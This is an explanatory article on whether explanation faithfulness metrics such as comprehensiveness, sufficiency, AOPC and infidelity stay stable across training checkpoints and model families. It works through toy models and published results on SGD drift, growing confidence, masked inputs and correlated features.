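# Stability of explanation faithfulness scores across training epochs and model families

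## What a faithfulness score measures and what stability would mean

Explanation faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation of a machine-learning model's output reflects what the model does. Researchers most often measure it by removing the parts of an input that the explanation ranks as important and recording how much the model's output changes. A paper typically reports one faithfulness score for one trained model. But the developers could have stopped training earlier or later, and a second run from a different random start would have produced a different model with similar accuracy. Faithfulness scores are stable to the extent that they stay the same across these alternative models and across models of a different design.

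### Attributions and faithfulness

A neural network uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output, and nobody can read the reasons for a particular output directly from them. Explanation methods try to supply those reasons. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, an edge in a graph) an importance value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents an attribution method as a function Φ(f, x) that returns d numbers, where f is the model and x is an input with d features. Because the function depends on f, the attribution can change when the model changes, even if the input does not.

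Several explanation methods recur in this literature. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. LIME feeds the model many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute when they combine words, and many researchers have treated them as importance values.

An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation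 in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) notes that a copy of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to people, while a list of the features people say they would rely on themselves would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

Human approval therefore cannot serve as the test of faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer a graded measure and suggest, among other options, grading faithfulness separately for particular models and tasks. The same method could then be faithful on one model and much less so on another. Their argument does not establish how large such differences are, or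 whether they also arise between two points in the training of a single model.

### Scoring by removal

Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Most proxies for attributions remove the features with the highest attribution values and measure the effect.

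Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the full input x. The class stays fixed as features disappear. Let R be the set of features that the explanation ranks highest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two quantities:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

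A good score is high for comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the supposedly important words lowered the model's confidence, and low for sufficiency, meaning that those words alone nearly preserved the prediction.

Suppose a model gives the invented review "warm funny film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution method assigns "funny" the highest value, so R contains only that word. If the probability falls to 0.40 when the model receives "warm film", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If the probability is 0.80 when the model receives "funny" alone, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and both scores are fairly good.

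Either quantity can be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME, meaning the model was on average more confident with only the words LIME selected than with the whole passage.

Both definitions need a decision about how many features go into R. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids a single cut-off by averaging over several. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced it for images. With xₖ for the input after k removals, most important first, the score for one input is

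AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L

and the reported figure is the average over a set of inputs. (Samek and colleagues used the classifier's output score, which need not be a probability.) They overwrote square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, went through the first 100 regions, about 16 per cent of the image, and repeated the whole procedure ten times to dampen the effect of the random values. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the formula to text by removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words or word pieces, known as tokens. A larger AOPC is better when it averages comprehensiveness, and a smaller one when it averages sufficiency.

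The flip fraction ignores probabilities and looks at the decision:

flip fraction = features removed when the predicted class first changes ÷ all features

In the film review, deleting "funny" already takes the probability below one half, so the flip fraction is one third, and lower is better. The procedure goes back to *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019). Serrano and Smith set attention weights inside the network to zero, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. They excluded inputs whose decision never changed, even with every weight at zero. This is reasonable for comparing rankings on one model, but it can mislead when comparing checkpoints, because the set of inputs that never flip can change, and the two averages then describe different inputs.

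For images, the usual pair of scores is deletion and insertion, from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The area is small if the probability falls quickly, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels in the same order, and again measures the area, but here higher is better. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Deletion resembles AOPC, except that AOPC subtracts each probability from the starting one. A model that starts out less confident can therefore get a better deletion score even if its explanation is no better.

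Infidelity works differently. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the attribution as a forecast. Let I be a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and φ the list of attribution values. Then

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The product I·φ is the change in output that the attribution implies, the second term is the change that actually occurs, and E is the average over many draws of I. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order, so doubling every attribution generally changes it, while comprehensiveness, AOPC and the flip fraction stay the same.

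### What moves when training continues

Developers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment. Accuracy on held-out data, the examples kept out of training, usually rises quickly and then levels off. The accuracy plateau is the period when it no longer changes appreciably, and training often continues well into it. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Measurements that involve random choices can also have seeds, as with the random pixels used by Samek and colleagues. A model family is a group of models with a common architecture or training recipe, such as BERT, RoBERTa or Olmo 3, which are all families of language models.

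Write fₜ for the model at checkpoint t. Its faithfulness score is then

score at t = average over inputs x of M(fₜ, x, Φ(fₜ, x), removal rule)

where M is the metric. Five things go in: the model's parameters, the explanation method Φ, the inputs, the way of removing features, and the metric. Each of them matters in practice.

A faithfulness score depends on the explanation method, even when everything else is fixed. On one classifier of film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, against 0.058 for a random ordering of the words. The score also depends on the inputs. Samek and colleagues scored gradient heatmaps for a single network trained on the MIT Places photographs. The heatmaps beat a random ordering on held-out MIT Places images, at least over the first removals, but did worse than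 random on images from SUN397, another collection of scenes.

The removal rule affects scores. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image, partly because a classifier can misread an isolated patch on a blank canvas and may, for example, take an oval patch for a balloon. Starting from the blur raised the insertion scores of every method they tried. Metrics can also disagree with one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first.

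That leaves the parameters, the only one of the five that further training changes. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) illustrates how much they can matter. It ranks a text network's internal representations by attention weight and erases them starting with the highest. In a standard LSTM, an older type of text network, the decision on several datasets flipped only after a large fraction had been erased. With the same explanation method, it flipped much sooner in two variants designed to keep those representations distinct from one another. Researchers can also train a model to change the score deliberately. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) includes the insertion and deletion metrics in the training objective.

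The model's parameters affect the score through both the attribution Φ(fₜ, x) and the model's outputs on the altered inputs. The score can therefore change because the explanation got better or worse at identifying what the model uses, or because the model now responds differently to sentences with missing words, which are unlike anything in its training data. Lyu and colleagues advise evaluators to separate the model's capacity from the quality of the explanation, which a single score does not do.

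### Three questions that papers merge

Stability of explanations over training can mean at least three things. The attributions themselves can stay the same, their faithfulness score can stay the same, or the score can keep ranking methods or models in the same order. Researchers measure the first by comparing attribution lists from two checkpoints, for instance by rank correlation or by the overlap of the top few features. A change in the attributions between checkpoints is explanation drift. Researchers measure the second kind of stability by comparing scores and the third by comparing rankings.

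The merging of the first two has a respectable origin in an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that view, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same decisions is unfaithful, so drift on the plateau looks like a defect in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption without defending it, and Lyu and colleagues reject it because different sorting algorithms can return the same list by quite different steps. The objection seems right, and the assumption is weaker still on an accuracy plateau, because equal accuracy does not guarantee equal decisions. Two checkpoints that are each right on 90 per cent of examples can disagree on as many as 20 per cent if their errors fall on different inputs.

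An attribution that never changes isn't necessarily a good one either. Besides infidelity, Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution when the input shifts slightly. They observe that an explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible max-sensitivity, though it is useless. Stability when the model changes isn't necessarily good either. Sarpong and Commey describe a standard check in which researchers replace a network's parameters with random numbers and expect the attribution to change substantially. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of drawing heatmaps, fails this check, so its maps would presumably also look stable across checkpoints.

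The film review shows how the first two questions can have different answers. Here are invented outputs for the review at three checkpoints on a plateau. All three checkpoints classify the full review as positive with the same confidence.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for "warm funny film" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability for "warm film" | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
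| Probability for "funny film" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Probability for "funny" | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Probability for "warm" | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Word with the highest attribution | funny | warm | funny |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Between A and B, the top-ranked word in the attribution changes, but the faithfulness scores stay the same. The model has switched from relying on one word to relying on the other, and the explanation correctly identifies the word it uses each time. Anyone who measured only drift would still report instability.

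Between A and C, the attribution stays the same but comprehensiveness drops from 0.50 to 0.15. The model has learned to use "warm" as a second cue, so removing "funny" no longer lowers the model's confidence much. A gradient method can miss this entirely because it measures only the effect of tiny changes around the full sentence, while comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing a whole word. It is hard to say whether the explanation has become less faithful. "Funny" is no longer necessary for the prediction, but it is still enough for it, which is why sufficiency has not changed.

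Explanation methods can keep the same ranking even when their scores change. Petsiuk and colleagues scored four heatmap methods on two image classifiers with different designs, ResNet50 and VGG16, using the same set of photographs. The methods included their own, RISE, which averages many random masks; Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network; and the sliding window, which covers one patch of the image at a time.

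| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

Every score differs between the two networks, but the four methods rank in the same order in all four columns. The order of the networks depends on the metric. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier. This is true of insertion, but on deletion, where lower is better, VGG16 scores better for every method. The experiment therefore supports a firm conclusion about which method to prefer, but it doesn't show which network has the more faithful explanations.

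RISE depends on random masks, so Petsiuk and colleagues ran it three times. On VGG16, its deletion score had a standard deviation of 0.0025, not much smaller than its 0.0034 lead over LIME. Any definition of stability has to allow for such variation, since it will appear even in repeated measurements of one frozen checkpoint. A sensible minimum is to call a score stable over a plateau when it varies no more between checkpoints than between repeated measurements of a single checkpoint, with the method, inputs, removal rule and metric held fixed.

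## Why a score can change while accuracy stays the same

Accuracy depends only on which class a model predicts for unaltered inputs. A faithfulness score also depends on how confident the model is and on what it outputs when features are missing. Two checkpoints can therefore predict the same class for every held-out example and still get quite different scores. At least four mechanisms could cause such differences late in training, and each would produce a different pattern of change. All of them require the parameters to keep changing after accuracy has levelled off.

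### Parameters keep moving on a plateau

Developers mostly train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each adjustment to the parameters from a small random batch of examples. Because the batches differ, the adjustments are noisy, and the parameters keep shifting even where the average adjustment is close to zero. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five image classifiers that had finished training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. The steps stayed about the same size, and the parameters kept moving away from their starting values, with the squared distance growing as a power of the number of steps.

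Distance between parameters is only weak evidence about explanations, because many parameter changes leave a network's outputs untouched. The kind of solution the parameters move towards matters more, and theorists disagree about which kind that is. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), SGD with a small learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) gets trapped near a connected set of equally good solutions and then drifts slowly along it. Many researchers expect this drift to lead to flat solutions, around which the training loss (the error that training minimises) rises only gently. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly and finds that the drift can also lead to sharper solutions, depending on the noise in the labels. Switching from random batches to the full training set stopped the drift.

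*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited process. In its simulations, SGD wandered between valleys of the loss before settling in one, and it settled later when the noise was stronger. Many developers also lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, which shrinks every step. Scores therefore have much more room to change during a plateau at a constant learning rate than during one at the end of such a schedule, and two studies of "late training" may not be comparable if their learning rate schedules differ.

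### The best attainable score depends on the model

Even a perfect explanation can get a mediocre score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with models so simple that the correct attributions are known. Two of them are weighted sums of four features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four features present, both models output 1.0, and the correct attribution for each feature is its weight. Edin and colleagues compute comprehensiveness as an AOPC over all four removals, without the zero term that Samek and colleagues include. For f₁, the cumulative falls in output after successive removals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90.

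Sufficiency uses the same average but removes the least important feature first, and lower is better. The falls for f₁ are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, an average of 0.50. For f₂ they are 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.35. Both explanations are exactly right, but f₂ scores better on both metrics because most of its output comes from one feature, while f₁'s output is spread over several.

The way a model combines features matters too. Two further models use logical operations, where ∨ ("or") needs at least one of two features and ∧ ("and") needs both:

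f₃ = 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∨ x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ ∧ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∧ x₄)

A single weight per feature can't describe these models, so Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removing features and recorded the highest and lowest averages. The highest average is the best comprehensiveness any explanation could achieve, and the lowest is the best sufficiency.

| Model | Best possible comprehensiveness | Best possible sufficiency |
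|---|---|---|
| f₁, spread weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| f₂, concentrated weights | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| f₃, "or" | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| f₄, "and" | 0.925 | 0.65 |

Removing one half of an "and" pair removes the whole term, while removing half of an "or" pair changes nothing because the other half is enough on its own. As a result, the worst possible ordering for f₄ has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, higher than the 0.60 of the best possible ordering for f₃.

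Suppose these models are checkpoints of a single run, and every example in the data has either all four features or none. All four models then output 1 when the features are present and 0 when they are absent. Their predictions, loss and accuracy are identical, so the training data does not favour one over another. Only a removal test, which gives the model three of the features without the fourth, can distinguish them.

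SGD alone would not turn f₁ into f₂ on such data. Since the four features are identical in every example, each update changes all four weights by the same amount and preserves the differences between them. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces these differences while the fit to the data keeps the sum of the weights fixed. A model that starts as f₂ therefore ends up with four weights of 0.25. Its comprehensiveness falls from 0.90 to 0.625 and its sufficiency worsens from 0.35 to 0.625, even though its attributions are correct throughout and its predictions don't change. Deeper networks can move between equivalent solutions in more ways, including the noise-driven drift described above.

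If a model comes to rely on more features during a plateau, both scores should therefore get worse, and if it comes to rely on fewer, both should improve. A shift from "or" to "and" combinations improves comprehensiveness but makes sufficiency worse. The two scores together give some clue to what has happened, but a single score does not. In the invented film review, the model moved towards "or" when "warm" became a second cue, so only comprehensiveness got worse.

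The toy models prove that a score can change while accuracy stays the same, but they don't show how large the effect is in a real training run. Edin and colleagues say that scores need correcting even between models that differ only in their seed, and propose normalised AOPC, which rescales each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model. Their experiments compared public models that differ in architecture or training data, so the claim about seeds is an inference from the mathematics. The inference is reasonable and should apply to checkpoints too, but the differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be small.

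### Confidence keeps growing after the model fits its training data

A classifier can become more confident without changing any decision. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, explain why this happens in the simplest case, a linear classifier with weights w. Write each training label as y = +1 or −1. The usual loss for one example is

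loss = log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Once the classifier has found such weights, doubling all of them makes the loss smaller on every example, and doubling them again makes it smaller still. No finite weights minimise the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. The theorem gives the rate. After t steps,

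w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed vector and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The length of w therefore grows like log t.

The direction of the weight vector w also keeps changing. The gap to its final direction shrinks only like 1/log t, while the training loss falls much faster, like 1/t. The loss can therefore appear to have converged while the relative sizes of the weights, and hence the correct attributions, are still changing.

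Soudry and colleagues observed the same growth in a convolutional network trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, while the norm (overall size) of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because the network also became more confident about the images it got wrong.

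A small invented classifier shows what growing confidence does to a faithfulness score. It has three features, a, b and c, and gives the positive class the probability

p = sigmoid(s(2a + b + c − 1.5))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The factor s stands for the overall size of the weights. Changing it never changes a decision, since the class depends only on whether the bracket is positive. Take the input (1, 1, 1) and remove a first, then b, then c. The bracket goes from 2.5 to 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

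| | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the full input | 0.924 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Drop after removing a | 0.302 | 0.262 | 0.119 |
| Drop after removing a and b | 0.547 | 0.724 | 0.881 |
| Drop after removing all three | 0.742 | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| AOPC over the three removals | 0.530 | 0.644 | 0.666 |
| Removals until the class flips | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Comprehensiveness with one removal falls from 0.302 to 0.119, which suggests that the explanation has become less faithful, while AOPC rises from 0.530 to 0.666, which suggests the opposite. The flip fraction stays at two thirds, as it should, because the explanation puts the features in the same order and the model uses them in the same proportions. Keeping only feature a also gives a bracket of 0.5, so sufficiency falls from 0.302 to 0.119 too, but lower sufficiency is better, so it agrees with AOPC.

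Both numbers change because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At s = 4, the model's probability on the full input is so high that removing a still leaves it at 0.88. Removing b as well lowers it to 0.12.

During a plateau, s is unlikely to increase fourfold, because logarithmic growth is slow. In the CIFAR-10 network, the last layer's norm rose by 36 per cent between epochs 400 and 4,000. Raising s from 1 to 1.36 increases AOPC from 0.530 to 0.596 but barely changes the drop after one removal, which goes from 0.302 to 0.304. That drop peaks a little above s = 1 and then declines. The comparison is rough, because the other layers can also change the scale of the output, but it suggests a gradual effect that researchers could miss between neighbouring checkpoints and see clearly between distant ones.

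The theorem applies to linear models trained without weight decay on data they can fit completely. Soudry and colleagues extend it to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer. Weight decay keeps the weights finite, which limits this mechanism, but it also drives the redistribution of weights in the example with four identical features.

Where the conditions roughly hold, scores based on probabilities should change smoothly through the plateau and held-out loss should rise, while the flip fraction should stay the same. Researchers can check for this by scoring the sigmoid's input instead of its output probability. In the example, removing a reduces that input from 2.5s to 0.5s, a fall of 80 per cent at every value of s. Infidelity is more sensitive to s than the other metrics because it depends on the size of the attributions. At s = 4, the gradient of p with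 respect to a is less than a hundredth of its value at s = 1, though a still ranks first.

### Training does not constrain the outputs on altered inputs

Removal metrics test a model on inputs that rarely or never appeared in its training data, such as a sentence with half its words replaced by a mask token or a photograph with grey squares in it. The training loss has no term for these off-distribution inputs, so it does not correct any drift in the model's outputs on them. Accuracy on ordinary held-out examples would not reveal the drift either.

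*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative, and measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every altered input is then the same single mask token. The dictionary does not contain that token, so the model's output for it depends on BERT's pretraining, the random seed and other training settings.

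Suppose that at one checkpoint a model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.50, so comprehensiveness for "excellent" is 0.45. At a later checkpoint, the mask token's probability has risen to 0.80 but every real word is classified exactly as before. Comprehensiveness for "excellent" is now 0.15. For "awful", which the model classifies as negative with a probability of 0.95, comprehensiveness rises from 0.45 to 0.75. The average over equal numbers of positive and negative words stays the same, but over a test set made up mostly of positive words it would fall considerably.

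Researchers disagree about why off-distribution inputs are a problem. Hase and colleagues trace the best-known objection to Sara Hooker and colleagues, who argued that performance might fall after features are removed because the input is unusual, not because information was lost. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model the cause is clear, since the output changed when the features were replaced. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and would be surprised to hear that it partly reflects the random seed. The reply is right about a single frozen model, but Hooker's objection still applies when someone compares checkpoints to find out why their scores differ, because a change in how the model handles mask tokens and a change in what it learned about words produce the same kind of difference.

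Hase and colleagues also tried a remedy called Counterfactual Training, which makes inputs with missing words part of the training distribution. It adds to each batch a copy of every example with randomly selected words removed, often most of them, and the label unchanged. They trained ten BERT models per dataset in the standard way and ten with this addition. Test accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points lower with Counterfactual Training, on average over six datasets. The LIME scores, computed separately for each model, changed much more, as the table shows on a scale from 0 to 1.

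| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.822 | 0.753 | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| BoolQ | 0.520 | 0.363 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 0.476 | 0.340 | −0.161 | −0.149 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.339 | 0.221 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
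| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.398 | 0.286 | −0.052 | −0.059 |

Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap on any of them. Sufficiency got clearly worse on SNLI, improved slightly on BoolQ and changed only within the margin of error on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs inflate the scores of ordinary models, because it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes these models' confidence to an extreme.

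This is good evidence that comprehensiveness can differ a lot between models of nearly equal accuracy, but weaker evidence about the cause. A model trained to classify sentences with most words missing may learn to use every available cue, so that any one of them is enough. That would make it more like the "or" model, which gets a lower comprehensiveness even for a perfect explanation. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of familiarity. It also compares separate runs with different training data, whereas the data doesn't change in this way during a plateau in a single run.

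Late in training, this mechanism should change the score in no consistent direction. Outputs on masked inputs may shift one way in one run and the other way in the next. The effect on the score should depend on the removal rule, since a model's outputs can become more positive on inputs with mask tokens without changing on shortened sentences. Scoring the same checkpoints under two removal rules would check for this and takes little compute. If the two series of scores diverge, part of the change comes from how the model responds to a particular kind of removal.

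### Correlated features make rankings unstable

The mechanisms so far can change a score even when the explanation stays the same. When features are correlated, the explanation itself may change, because a model can do equally well by relying on either of two features that carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this familiar observation into a theorem: when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The three words have precise meanings in the theorem:

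- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" here means consistent with the attribution values. The theorem assumes that those values describe the model correctly, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

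The proof also assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which j has the larger attribution and another in which k does. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including the one in which k has the larger attribution. The ranking is not faithful to that model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer, using the proof language Lean.

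The result follows almost entirely from the assumption, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument for the assumption starts with two features, j and k, that play interchangeable roles in the data. If a model relies more on j, swapping its two inputs gives a model that predicts equally well on average but relies more on k. If the training algorithm has no built-in preference between the features and involves some randomness, each order should come up half the time. This step requires that the two attributions are never exactly equal, and they call their argument for that informal.

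To test the idea, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds on the Wisconsin breast cancer data (569 samples, 30 features). XGBoost builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They computed attributions with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over many combinations of the others, and then averaged the absolute values over test samples.

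Two of the features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped between seeds 48 per cent of the time, close to chance. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2 per cent of the time, because one is clearly more important than the other. High correlation alone is therefore not enough to make the order unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

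In the headline figures for breast cancer, 162 of 435 pairs of features (37 per cent) flipped more than a tenth of the time, but each seed also used a different split of training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues fixed both sets and varied only the seed, the number fell to 102, or 23 per cent. When they also switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings, so this kind of instability needs a source of randomness as well as correlated features.

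The theorem is about explanation drift and doesn't directly cover faithfulness scores. In a linear model with two identical features whose weights sum to 1, one seed might give weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1). The correct explanation then reverses but the score stays the same, as with checkpoints A and B of the film review, because comprehensiveness, averaged over the two removals, is 1.0 both times. If a third seed gives (0.5, 0.5), comprehensiveness is 0.75, for the same reason that f₁ scores lower than f₂. A stable ranking would not be an improvement here, since for two interchangeable features it is wrong for half of the models.

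It is less clear whether the same thing happens within a single run. Caraker and colleagues compared separately trained models, whereas each checkpoint starts from the parameters of the one before. In the linear example with identical features, SGD without weight decay preserves the initial difference between the weights, so their order never flips. In a boosted model, later trees don't change earlier ones, so a feature that gains an early lead tends to keep it. Correlated features are therefore a strong reason to expect different rankings from different seeds, but a weaker reason to expect them from neighbouring checkpoints, where a flip requires noise or weight decay to shift reliance from one feature to the other.

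More training does not necessarily make word rankings more consistent across seeds. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on film-review sentences with five seeds, and ranked neighbouring words by the attention they received. After one epoch, 14.5 per cent of the pairs were unstable across seeds. The percentage was the same after three epochs, and the same three pairs, including "not" and "bad", still changed order between seeds. The researchers regard the result as preliminary, since attention weights fall outside the theorem, and three epochs is a short run.

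## Scores and attributions followed through a single training run

The direct way to test whether faithfulness scores stay stable after accuracy levels off is to compute them at several checkpoints saved from that point on. Researchers seldom do this. Dhayalkar (2026) observes in *Reasoning Stabilization Point* that papers typically report explanations for one selected checkpoint. Six studies follow explanations through a training run. Four of them measured how the attributions changed, or how well they agreed with a known answer. The other two computed faithfulness scores at several checkpoints, but only one included checkpoints with the same task performance, and it had only two of these.

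### Faithfulness while accuracy is still rising

A graph network makes predictions about connected items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Each item is a node and each connection is an edge, and an explanation usually gives importance values to the edges. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) followed explanations of such networks through training on two datasets. Cora is a citation network, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. BA-Shapes is an artificial graph with small house-shaped patterns added, and the task is to identify which part of a house, if any, each node belongs to.

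Their metric extends infidelity to explanations that are more complicated than a list of attribution values. Let p be the simplified function that the explanation supplies in place of the network f, and let I be a random change to the graph x. Then

unfaithfulness = E[((p(x) − p(x − I)) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

If p is linear, this is the same as infidelity, and lower is again better.

On both datasets, every explanation method became less faithful as test accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues think this is because an undertrained network behaves more like a linear function, which a simple explanation can describe well. That is plausible, but larger outputs could also produce this result. The output f is an unbounded class score, and such scores tend to grow as a network trains. If all the network's outputs double and the explanation doubles with them, unfaithfulness quadruples, although the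 explanation is no worse in relative terms. An untrained network that gives almost the same output for every graph has gradients near zero, so a gradient explanation of it gets an almost perfect score. Dividing the squared error by the average squared change in output would remove the effect of scale and show whether faithfulness still declined.

For BA-Shapes, Wang and colleagues also checked the explanations against the edges of the planted houses. They measured agreement with ROC-AUC, here the probability that a random house edge has a higher importance value than a random other edge. For four methods, agreement improved as accuracy rose, while faithfulness got worse. The four included saliency maps, which are plain gradients, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

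These two trends are compatible because the house edges reflect how the dataset was built, and a poorly trained network may not use them yet. High agreement with them early in training is therefore a bad sign. Two other methods, PGExplainer and a version of GNNExplainer, picked out the house edges even when the network was still inaccurate, probably because they had found a pattern in the graph that the network was not yet using.

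Wang and colleagues plotted these results against accuracy rather than epochs. Checkpoints from a plateau would overlap on the accuracy axis, so the plot cannot show whether faithfulness continued to change after accuracy stopped rising.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) constructed a better kind of known answer in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the labels. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network can then beat 50 per cent accuracy only by using the altered region. If its accuracy is close to 100 per cent, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside that region, and that share should rise as accuracy rises during training.

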